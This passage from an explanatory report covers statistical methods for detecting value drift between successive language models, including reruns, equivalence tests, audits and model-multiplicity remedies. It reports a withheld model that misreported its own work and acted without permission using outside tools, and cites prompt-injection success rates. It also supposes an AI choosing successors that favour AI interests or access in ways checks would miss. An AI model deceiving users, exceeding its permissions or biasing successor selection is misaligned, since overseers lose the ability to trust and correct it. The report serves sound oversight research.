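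Few companies will train a large model 19 times for a comparison, so most will have to assume that results follow a bell curve and check that assumption on smaller models. In the example, the formula gives a probability of about 7% for a result at least as far from the mean as 74%, in either direction. That figure depends partly on the bell-curve assumption, which five runs are too few to test.

### The predecessor is also one draw

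If the successor is compared only with the predecessor, the model users know, the result depends on which run that predecessor happened to be. The successor has moved by 14 points if the predecessor was the run at 60%, but by only 4 if it was the run at 70%. The difference between the two recipes is the same in both cases. After an unusually low predecessor, the next model will probably approve more often even if nobody changes anything.

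Testers can count the predecessor as one of the five runs and train only four more if the company trained it once and released the result. If the company trained several models and released the one with the lowest approval rate, the predecessor is not a random draw from its recipe, and including it would lower the mean. The testers should then either leave it out or also include all the models the company trained alongside it but didn't release.

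### Many questions, many false alarms

A value profile may have hundreds of entries. If testers apply a 5% test to each of 200 questions, they should expect about ten alarms even when nothing has changed. The number will vary widely from run to run because the questions are not independent. The refusal study found that runs differ in their overall tendency to refuse, so one unusually permissive run could set off dozens of alarms.

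The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence for each question. Holm's method sorts the results by p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed. The smallest must be below 5% divided by the number of questions, the next below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. This works well when there is plenty of evidence, but with 200 questions and only five runs, the range in the example would widen to 51 points either side of 64%. No rise could then be significant, even if the successor approved every time, and the rank test would need 3,999 runs.

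Testers can avoid most of this by testing the profile as a whole. They take all 20 models, the successor and 19 runs of the old recipe, and calculate how far each model's approval rates are, on average, from the mean rates of the other 19. If nothing has changed, the successor has a one-in-20 chance of being the furthest from the rest. The test accounts for related questions because it keeps each model's profile intact. It also detects both rises and falls, so 19 runs are enough.

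An average distance can miss a large change on a single question, like successor Y's one change in the earlier ten-question example. Testers who worry about such changes can instead divide each gap by that question's usual spread and rank the models by their largest scaled gap. They have to choose between the two measures in advance.

If the successor falls outside the spread on individual questions, the company needs to train a second model with the successor's recipe to find out which of these results are false alarms. Asking the same models again won't help, because the false alarms come from chance differences between training runs, and each repeat measures the same trained model. Preferably, the company would also train a few more models with the old recipe, since both successors would fall outside a spread that was too small by chance.

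### "Inside" does not mean "unchanged"

If a successor falls inside the range, the test has only failed to show a difference. With only two runs of the old recipe, almost every successor would pass, however much the recipe had changed. A company that wants to claim that nothing important changed needs an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on that claim.

The testers choose a margin, the largest change they consider unimportant, say 5 points. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each end, at 5% each. In the example, the estimated change in the recipe's average is 10 points, with an interval from 1 to 19 if the new recipe has the same spread as the old one. Although the successor is inside the old recipe's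 range, the testers can't rule out that the new recipe raised approval by 19 points.

The result would have been inconclusive even if the successor had come out at exactly 64%, because the interval would have run from −9 to +9 points. Unlimited runs of the old recipe would narrow the interval only to about 6 points either way, so a single successor run can never establish equivalence within 5 points when runs vary this much. Five runs of each recipe would narrow it to about 4.5 points either way, which could establish equivalence, but only if the two averages were almost equal.

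Showing that two particular models behave alike is much easier. It takes many answers from each model but no repeat training runs, because the claim is about these two models and not the training procedures that produced them.

### An instrument with known doses

Jerry Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies laboratory practice to comparisons of this kind. (This Kaplan teaches at Stanford and is not the Anthropic scientist quoted earlier.) The paper treats a set of questions like a weighing scale, which a laboratory checks against itself and against known weights before trusting it.

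The questions covered self-interest (whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs), acceptance of human oversight, and harmful requests. For self-interest and oversight, there were 30 questions each, with six wordings per question, and another AI model classified the answers. Kaplan treated the question, not the wording, as the independent unit because answers to rewordings of the same question tend to agree.

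To check the instrument, Kaplan had every model answer every question twice, so the true difference between the two samples is zero. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

For the known weights, Kaplan fine-tuned versions of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all across versions. Kaplan compared the others with the version trained only on correct advice, because even harmless fine-tuning changes a model. With reasoning switched off, the correct-advice version of Qwen had a refusal rate on harmful requests 31 percentage points lower than the original's. If Kaplan had used the original as the baseline, that drop would have looked like an effect of the harmful advice.

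Kaplan then calculated the smallest change the instrument would detect 80% of the time. It was roughly 3 to 11 points for self-interest and oversight, and 11 to 23 points for the 35 harmful requests. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better classifier would hardly help, since the existing one accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise. When the instrument detected no change, Kaplan reported how large a change it could have missed, which is another form of the equivalence test.

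The most surprising result concerned models that reason before they answer. The table shows how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers on self-interest changed for the same Qwen models with reasoning on and off.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

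The model trained on 75% harmful advice passed an equivalence test with a 3-point margin when reasoning was on, but the same weights gave acceptable answers 30 points less often when reasoning was off.

The model doesn't seem to have been scheming, since misaligned reasoning preceded an acceptable answer in under 2% of cases. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning (a few hundred words at most) cut the shift at 75% from 21 points to 5, and replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to remove part of the shift. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that deliberation may restore the effect of the original safety training. Reasoning also moved every version towards the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences, but that can't account for a 30-point gap.

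Testers comparing values should therefore ask every question with reasoning on and again with it off, and record the results separately in the profile, because a successor could be inside the spread with reasoning on and far outside it with reasoning off. They should also keep separate entries for each subject matter, because an average can hide a change in one of them. In Kaplan's preliminary run, an average over seven kinds of behaviour showed no clear change while self-interest fell by about 18 points.

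Kaplan's check of a model against itself measures sampling noise, and a retrained model could differ by much more. Kaplan repeated three fine-tunes with a second seed, which gives a little evidence of how much. With reasoning on, the two 75% versions of Qwen shifted by 1.2 and 2.3 points, and the two 100% versions by 12.1 and 12.4. These pairs agree closely, but the runs trained adapters on one pretrained model, and three pairs are too few to estimate the spread.

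Kaplan also measured traits from the models' internal activity, and the seeds mattered more there. On some traits, two seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full effect of harmful training, while changing the test prompts moved the readings by only 1% to 3%. An error estimate based on the prompts alone would have made the readings seem far more precise than they were.

### An objection to using reruns as the standard

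Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns against using the variation between training seeds as the standard of significance. An ordinary significance test for two models accounts for chance in which questions the testers picked and which answers the models gave. By that test, two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds can differ significantly. In an extreme case, training fails with one of the seeds, and the difference between the two models is real.

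Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed. If the seed made no real difference, about 5% of the pairs should have differed significantly at the 5% level. More than that did on nq, a set of factual questions, and fewer did on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short passage. The variation between seeds can therefore be a stricter or looser standard than the usual significance test, depending on the benchmark.

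This is a good objection to using reruns to decide whether two models differ. But an ordinary significance test can't show whether a company's new recipe caused the difference, so it makes sense to use both standards. Testers first establish that the successor and the predecessor really differ, then use reruns to see whether retraining alone would produce a difference that large.

Wang's methods let the first stage detect much smaller differences. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if testers treat their scores as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, because both tend to fail on the same problems. Averaging many answers to each problem reduces it further, to between 2 and 4 points.

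Randomness in sampling affects each question separately, so testers can calculate its effect on an average from the results on individual questions. Wang points out that this calculation fails for training seeds, because one seed can shift the answers to many questions together. The second stage therefore requires further training runs to measure these shared shifts.

### What published comparisons used as a yardstick

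Several groups compared successive versions of language models in 2026. The three independent audits described here all found large changes, but none retrained a model to see how much retraining alone would change it.

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive versions from each of four lines of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). It used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety. Across the eight version changes, the 40 score changes averaged 8.0 points in size, and nearly half were decreases. Qwen's score on one fairness benchmark rose from 41% to 65%, then fell to 43%.

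For comparison, Fan and colleagues pooled each line's results across its three versions, as if the model had never changed, and simulated scores from the pooled rates. The simulated changes averaged 2.2 points, and the average exceeded 3.3 points in only one simulation in a thousand. Fan and colleagues present the ratio as a description rather than a significance test, because the simulation does not account for every version having answered the same questions.

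Sampling alone would produce a difference of roughly 2.2 points in an unchanged model. Retraining would increase that by an unknown amount. Two draws from a bell curve differ on average by 1.13 standard deviations, so chance differences between runs would need a standard deviation of about 7 points to produce an average change of 8, twice the 3.4 points that Chang and colleagues found for overall refusal rates. Retraining alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole change, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks and models differ. Some of the new versions were also larger than the old ones, so the audit can't show which part of the recipe was responsible.

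In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide how much to invest in a start-up whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The study compared four models from September 2025 with the successors their makers offered a year later. All the models favoured founders from elite universities, but the overall pattern of nine biases differed significantly between each original model and its successor. DeepSeek's older model gave elite founders more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have missed the main form of the successor's bias.

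Facchini compared these changes with the variation across repeated queries and with a second audit five weeks later. The second audit showed that the same model can score differently at different times. The advantage for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the fall was not significant once Facchini allowed for the small number of founders' names. Facchini could test only OpenAI's pair on the same day. The original scored 0.37 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.34, a difference of 0.03, compared with the successor's change of 0.17 over the next five weeks.

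The study also shows how corrections and equivalence tests affect real results. The advantage for elite founders, measured in money, differed between the two OpenAI models with a p-value of 0.024, but this rose to 0.60 after Holm's correction for 36 tests. For GPT-4.1, which was still available under its old name after a year, equivalence tests let Facchini rule out a change of 0.20 standard deviations in five of the model's nine biases, but a change of 0.10 in none.

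*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports the largest changes, in AI reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 62% of 183 papers worth accepting, and Opus 5.5 rated 10% worth accepting. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from rejection to acceptance in either comparison. Guo set the criterion for a change, a fall of at least 25 points, before collecting these reviews, as the first step of the procedure above requires.

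Guo's "re-runs" are repeat queries to the same model, and they changed the verdict on between zero and five papers. Retraining with the same recipe would produce a gap as large as the 52-point fall one time in 20 only if training runs had a standard deviation of about 19 points, more than five times the figure for overall refusal rates. But the models gave nearly every paper one of the two middle ratings, so a modest change in strictness could flip many verdicts. The two Opus versions still ranked the papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a set of 57. A different recipe remains a much more likely explanation than chance, but acceptance rates may vary more between training runs than refusal rates do.

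Outside auditors have little choice about which spread to compare a successor against, because they can query a model as often as they like but don't have the data and code to retrain it. Developers have both, so their reports are the natural place to look for repeated training runs.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compares the model with named earlier models. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment and worse than Anthropic's more capable recent models. It also found small regressions, for example in how readily Sonnet 5 follows harmful instructions from whoever deploys it. Anthropic tested snapshots from Sonnet 5's development too, but the summary of alignment findings doesn't mention rerunning either Sonnet model's training recipe. Readers of that summary therefore can't tell whether the regressions came from the new recipe or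 would have disappeared with another random seed.

The card does report some results with reasoning both on and off, as Kaplan recommends. Attackers who hid instructions in material that Sonnet 4.6 read while coding succeeded in 12.7% of attempts with reasoning on and 45.3% with it off.

The result can also depend on which earlier model the successor is compared with. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

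### A judgement against a fixed standard

A company can decide not to release a model without knowing how much its reruns would vary. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company judged that the model did not meet its safety standard.

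OpenAI decided against releasing the model partly because of how it compared with its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed in two areas, as Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. But Jain also said the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely, which is a judgement about the model itself.

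A model that deceives users too often is unfit for release, whether the cause was the recipe or the seed, and even if half the reruns of its predecessor's recipe did the same. Testers who apply a fixed limit still have to allow for sampling error and the choice of questions, but they don't need a reference set.

A fixed limit can also catch a gradual change that comparisons with the previous model would miss. If the approval rate for cancelling orders rose by 3 percentage points with each successor, each model would probably fall inside a range as wide as the one in the example, but after ten generations the rate would have risen by 30 points.

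## What to do about a difference inside the set

If a test finds that a successor falls within the spread of its predecessor's reruns, chance alone could explain the change in its values. The change may still be for better or worse, so the company has to decide whether to release the model. Lenders and employers face a similar decision when several models predict equally well, and fairness researchers disagree about what those firms owe the people affected.

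### Equal accuracy and the choice of model

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) write in *Model Multiplicity* that a lender with many equally accurate models can choose one that treats groups more equally, or one that relies on things applicants can change, without losing accuracy. They add that the lender also has to explain itself to an applicant whom its model rejects but another equally accurate model would have accepted. Saying that it used the most accurate model doesn't explain the rejection, because the other model is just as accurate.

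Better models won't necessarily disagree less. In theory, models that approach the best possible predictions must also approach one another. But Black and colleagues point out that in practice developers often gain accuracy by using more complex models, which are more sensitive to random choices in training, so disagreement can rise along with accuracy.

The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that nobody has a right to any particular model. A lender that switches to a fairer model therefore does no wrong to people who would have fared better under the old one. Black and colleagues, who cite Kim, add that a lender doesn't need to reject any particular applicant to keep its model accurate.

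Both arguments also apply to values. Users have no right to the predecessor's exact answers, so a company may change them. But suppose rerunning the successor's training recipe produces a model that is just as capable and approves of reading the employee's messages in 42% of its answers instead of 50%. An employee whose messages the successor agreed to read could ask why the company didn't release the other model, and the company couldn't cite capability scores as the reason.

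Black and colleagues distinguish arbitrary choices, which nobody thought about, from random ones, which somebody deliberately left to chance. By this definition, a company that trains one successor model and releases it without looking at its values has chosen those values arbitrarily, even though a random-number generator supplied the seed.

To avoid arbitrary choices, they want developers to write down and justify every property an acceptable model must have. A lender's "meta-rule", as they call it, might require 95% accuracy, nearly equal true positive rates across groups, and the use of only recent banking activity. Developers should also record their budget and other practical limits, so that outsiders can judge whether they searched hard enough.

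The meta-rule should specify the outcome developers want, not a procedure they hope will produce it. Removing race from a model's inputs may leave its predictions unchanged, because other inputs can carry the same information. Similarly, a successor model may still approve of reading private messages after a company removes examples about surveillance from the training data. A rule that limits how often the model approves would be safer.

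When several models satisfy the rule, Black and colleagues suggest a majority vote among them where consistency matters most, as in government decisions. For frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show, the developer can draw a model at random each time. For hiring and lending, they suggest that each firm draw one model at random and keep it, so that different firms don't all reject the same people.

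None of these options fits a language model perfectly. A vote among five reruns takes about five times as much computation per answer. Drawing a model at random for each conversation would make the assistant inconsistent. Drawing one successor for all users takes little computation, but when a single company serves millions of people, they don't get the variety that separate lenders would provide.

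### A duty to search for a better model

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that American law should require companies to look for fairer models before using one in employment, housing or credit. They focus on disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, intentionally or not. Equally accurate models can differ in their disparate impact, so when one model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory one almost always exists. Developers probably won't find it by accident, because each choice they make in building a model rules out alternatives they never test.

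Black and colleagues would place the duty to search for a less discriminatory model on the company, because its developers already try many candidates, while a rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the money to build an alternative. A company defending a model with discriminatory effects would need to show that it had made a reasonable search, and new regulations could require the search as part of development. No court had addressed the question when they wrote, though they found support for the duty in existing law.

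That support has since weakened in American credit law. On 21 July 2026, a federal rule removed disparate-impact liability from the main credit discrimination regulation, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped pursuing such claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Two organisations sued on 29 October to block the credit rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. Lenders can still face liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*).

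A duty to search would be hard to define even with firm legal support. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) warn in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* of difficult ambiguities in applying the idea to algorithms. For example, a court would have to decide how much accuracy a lender may lose before an alternative no longer counts as equally good. If a lender tries 1,000 models and keeps the one with the smallest racial gap on its test data, that gap will be small partly by chance and may be wider among new applicants.

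Civil rights law doesn't cover most value questions, such as whether an assistant should approve of office surveillance, so here the argument supports a standard of conduct and not a legal duty. If a company dislikes how a new model's values differ from its predecessor's, it should not excuse the change as chance until it has looked for an equally capable model without it. It can start by repeating the post-training with a few new random seeds.

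### The people who lose by chance

Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues argue in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) that a choice between equally good models may seriously harm one person even if it makes no difference on average. Job applicants about whom the good models disagree can't learn from past results which applications are worth their time. If they follow the advice that came with a rejection, the next model update may make their effort useless. These unpredictable cases are more common in some protected groups than in others, and Ganesh and colleagues argue that the extra unpredictability could itself count as discrimination under Canadian employment law.

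Creel and Hellman hold that arbitrary decisions are a problem only when everyone uses the same algorithm, because otherwise a person rejected by one lender can try another. In their 2022 paper, Black and colleagues reply that American credit laws seem to guard against arbitrary decisions whether or not the applicant has alternatives. A shared model is a concern on either view, and Ganesh and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a recruitment company whose clients include more than a third of the Fortune 100.

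A widely used language model raises the same concern, because choosing one successor affects all its users at once. If 1,000 managers ask whether they may read an employee's messages, an approval rate of 50% instead of 40% means about 100 more approvals.

### When the choice of model isn't enough

The 2025 study of hospital patients described earlier casts doubt on how much a better choice of model can achieve when a resource is scarce. Suppose 400 patients would benefit equally from a care programme with 250 places. Any 250 of them would be an equally good choice, and two lists drawn at random would share only about 156 names. Models trained on similar data tend to rank patients similarly, so a hospital that always enrols the top-ranked patients may get nearly the same list from each model.

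The study partly attributes the problem to incomplete methods of sampling the Rashomon set, to strictly following each model's ranking, and to biases that lead all the good models to rate some qualified people as risky. In the example, a lottery would give each of the 400 patients a 62.5% chance of a place. Switching to another model might not help a patient whom all the models rank low.

A company that chooses among reruns can likewise get only the values that its recipe produces. If 20 reruns approve of reading messages in 36% to 44% of their answers, the company can't get a 10% approval rate by choosing among them. It may do better to change how people use the model, for example by requiring a human decision before the assistant opens anyone's private messages. That protects employees whichever successor the company releases.

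### Who picks the successor

Suppose a company trains ten candidate models and all of them pass its capability tests. If the models have different values, choosing a model also means choosing its values, and a company that ignores those differences leaves that choice to chance.

A company could give this task to an AI, since AI systems already lead part of the work of building their successors. That AI could favour candidates like itself, or candidates more willing to give AI systems resources and access, without lowering any capability score.

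The bias would be hard to notice in a single comparison. In the earlier example about cancelling a customer's order, approval rates had a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs. If that is the true standard deviation and the rates follow a bell curve, the highest rate among ten candidates will average about 6 points above the recipe's mean. That is well within the ordinary spread, so a test against reruns would not detect the bias.

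The company can make such a bias easier to detect by keeping the value profiles of the candidates it rejects. If the selector's preferences are unrelated to approval rates, it will pick the candidate with the highest rate one time in ten, and will do so three generations in a row one time in a thousand. People rather than the selector should write the selection rule and check the result, because an AI that writes both the rule and the tests could justify almost any choice.

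### Choosing among reruns

The simplest way to narrow the spread is to train several models and keep the one whose values are closest to the predecessor's or to a written standard. For small models, the whole set may be available to choose from. Rudin and colleagues describe an interactive tool that lets experts browse 1,365 good decision trees for the COMPAS data and look for one that fits their knowledge of the subject, even if nobody wrote that knowledge down beforehand. This makes it easy to find a satisfactory model, but it conflicts with using a documented rule, because an outsider can't check criteria that existed only in an expert's head.

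With a language model, the company can choose only among the few runs it can afford. Even a few can help a great deal on a single question. If the standard deviation is 3.8 points, one run typically misses the recipe's mean by about 3 points, and the closest of five by about 0.8. But if the standard is 10 points below the mean, the lowest of five runs will on average still be more than 5 points above it.

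Choosing the closest of several runs helps much less when the list of questions is long. If the answers to 200 questions vary independently between runs, every run will be close on some questions and far off on others, and the typical gap in the closest of five runs will be only about 6% smaller than in an average run. Choosing the closest run helps more when one overall tendency, such as strictness, affects many answers.

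The predecessor may also be a poor choice to copy, because the candidate nearest to it is the most likely to repeat its faults. A written standard avoids this problem, but only where it gives a definite answer. OpenAI's specification, for instance, sometimes permits conflicting answers. Selecting on test answers also favours models that do well for the wrong reasons, so the company should check the chosen model on new questions.

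### Reconciling models that disagree

Developers can also edit the models' predictions until they agree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes three methods for models that predict one of two outcomes.

Outlier correction changes the training data. If the good models' average prediction strongly contradicts an example's label, the program treats the label as a mistake and flips it. The developers then retrain the models.

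Local patching corrects one model at a time. For each new case, the method finds similar cases with known outcomes and checks whether the model's predictions for them are mostly too high or too low. If so, it shifts the new prediction the other way, unless the same shift would increase the error on the similar cases.

Pairwise reconciliation starts with the two models that disagree most. The program collects the cases on which one model's predictions are clearly higher than the other's, and uses the known outcomes to find which model does worse there. It then shifts that model's predictions by

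λ(y − f) + (1 − λ)(c − f)

where f is the model's average prediction for those cases, y is the share in which the outcome actually occurred, and c is the average prediction of all the models. The weight λ sets how much the outcomes count relative to the consensus.

Suppose model A gives a group of borrowers a 70% risk of default and model B gives them 40%. 45% actually defaulted, and the average prediction across all the models was 50%. Model A was less accurate, so with λ at 0.5 its predictions move by 0.5 × (45 − 70) + 0.5 × (50 − 70), or −22.5 points, to 47.5%. The program keeps the shift only if it reduces A's error by at least a set amount, then applies it to new borrowers on whom A and B disagree in the same direction. It repeats this with other pairs until the models nearly agree or no further shift helps.

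Haghighat and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, which covered income, rearrest, moving house and travel time. For each dataset, they kept the 25 best models from a pool that included logistic regressions, groups of decision trees and small neural networks. The table shows each method's change relative to averaging the 25 models' predictions, as a range from the lowest to the highest result on the four datasets. Two models "disagree" on a case if their predictions differ by more than 5 points. The measure in the last column is how far the final predictions are from the outcomes of similar cases.

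| Method | Accuracy | Disagreement between models | Error on similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local patching | −4.2% to −0.5% | −40% to −19% | −14% to −6% |
| Pairwise reconciliation | −0.7% to +2.6% | −99.8% to −91% | −5% to −1% |
| Outlier correction and reconciliation | +0.3% to +2.4% | −67% to −57% | −5% to −1% |
| All three | −0.7% to +2.4% | −99% to −88% | −11% to −3% |

Pairwise reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement, usually without reducing accuracy. Local patching always reduced accuracy when used alone, perhaps because it considered only five similar cases at a time. Correcting the labels of outliers before reconciliation left much more disagreement than reconciliation alone.

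Reconciliation changes the models only where they disagree, so it leaves any faults they all share. This is why the error on similar cases fell so little when Haghighat and colleagues used reconciliation alone. Afterwards the models agree almost everywhere, which could make a shared fault look like a well-supported conclusion.

The methods rely on known outcomes, so they are harder to apply to values. Without outcomes, the program can't determine which of two models did worse, and the formula loses the term that contains y. This leaves only a shift towards the average model, which may be no better than either of the two. A company could use its specification or human reviewers' judgements in place of outcomes, but the result would then depend on whose judgements it used. Outlier correction is especially risky here. If no good model reproduces one reviewer's answer, the reviewer may have made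 a mistake or may hold a considered minority view, and the program would overwrite the answer in either case.

Another drawback is that the company needs several trained models to reconcile, and it must then either train a single model to reproduce their combined answers or run all of them for each question.

### Training the successor to agree

Churn reduction requires only one new model. During training, developers penalize answers that differ from the previous model's. Research on churn goes back at least to a 2016 paper by Milani Fard and colleagues.

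In a simple version that penalises squared differences, the successor's approval rate on a question settles at

p = (1 − α)d + αo

where d is the rate that the new training data would produce, o is the predecessor's rate, and α is the weight on agreement. If the new data would lead to 50% and the predecessor approves in 40% of its answers, an α of 0.5 gives 45%. If the seed affects only d, the spread between reruns also halves, from 3.8 points to 1.9. The successor may still differ from its predecessor on questions unlike those in training.

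To use the method, the developers need only the predecessor's answers to the training prompts. But the same formula also slows changes that they want. Suppose the predecessor helps with 6% of a certain kind of dangerous request, and the new data alone would reduce this to 1%. With α at 0.5, the successor would help with 3.5%, so half of the excess over 1% would remain. With α at 0.9, nearly a fifth of the excess would remain after 16 generations, even if each generation's data alone would produce a rate of 1%.

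Developers can drop the penalty on questions where they want a change, but they have to know about the fault first. Training for perfect agreement on every question would make the first model's values permanent, including faults that nobody had found.

### Small differences over many generations

How much chance differences add up depends on what each model inherits. Suppose that every generation adds an independent random change with a standard deviation σ, and that a share k of the previous model's departure from the original average carries over to the next model. After n generations, the standard deviation is

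σ × √(1 + k² + k⁴ + … + k²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾)

If developers start each model from the previous one and nothing pulls its values back, k is 1 and the formula becomes σ√n. If they train every generation from scratch to one fixed standard, k is 0 and the spread stays at σ. The table uses a σ of 3.8 points.

| Share carried over | After 1 generation | After 4 | After 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
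| 90% | 3.8 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| None | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If everything carries over from one model to the next, the sixteenth model has about a one-in-three chance of being more than 15 points from where the series began, compared with less than one in 10,000 if every generation returns to the same standard. Yet neighbouring models are typically closer together in the drifting series, because each starts from the last one. They differ by about 3.8 points, compared with about 5.4 for two models trained separately to the same standard. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor could therefore mistake the drifting series for the more stable one. This is another reason to check every model against a fixed standard or the original value profile.

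Consistent selection in one direction adds up faster than chance variation. If the selector in the earlier example always picked the highest of ten candidates, and each shift carried over in full to the next generation, the approval rate would rise by more than 20 points after four generations. Chance alone would typically move it by less than 8 points in either direction.

A successor may inherit values through its training data, because models now write and grade some of the examples that train the next model. A small July 2026 experiment on "value dynamics" shows how this can work. A researcher trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the researcher trained the model on those. The researcher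 then measured the value again on separate prompts.

The product of two quantities estimates how far the kept answers' average score on a value will be from the average of all six answers. The first is the "spread", the standard deviation of the six scores, and the second is the "agreement", the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. If the six answers average 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should average about 0.55. Over 367 rounds, this estimate accounted for about 80% of the variation in the actual differences.

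The model's values then moved close to those of the kept answers. Using only measurements from the first round, the researcher could predict a run's final value with an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.43 for a prediction of no change. The values moved mostly early on and then levelled off, unlike those in the first row of the table, which keep drifting. One likely reason is that the answers became more alike, which left the judge less to choose from. In one run, the value had stopped moving but started again after the researcher mixed in answers from the original, untuned model. In another, a new judge that always preferred the least risky answer reversed a rise that had almost reached the top of the scale.

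In one set of runs that differed only in their seeds, some moved up and others moved down. The judge's agreement with the value depended on the answers it graded, which changed during training, so small early differences could grow. The first-round forecast could not predict this because it held that agreement constant.

The experiment used two small models, two behaviours and short loops without reinforcement learning, so its figures may not apply to the systems that companies release. But it does suggest that a company rerunning a recipe in which models select their own training data has to repeat the whole loop, because repeating only the last round would miss most of the variation. If those reruns scatter in both directions, almost any successor will fall inside their spread, so the company would do better to measure the value against a fixed standard after every round, while it can still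 change the judge or add more varied answers.
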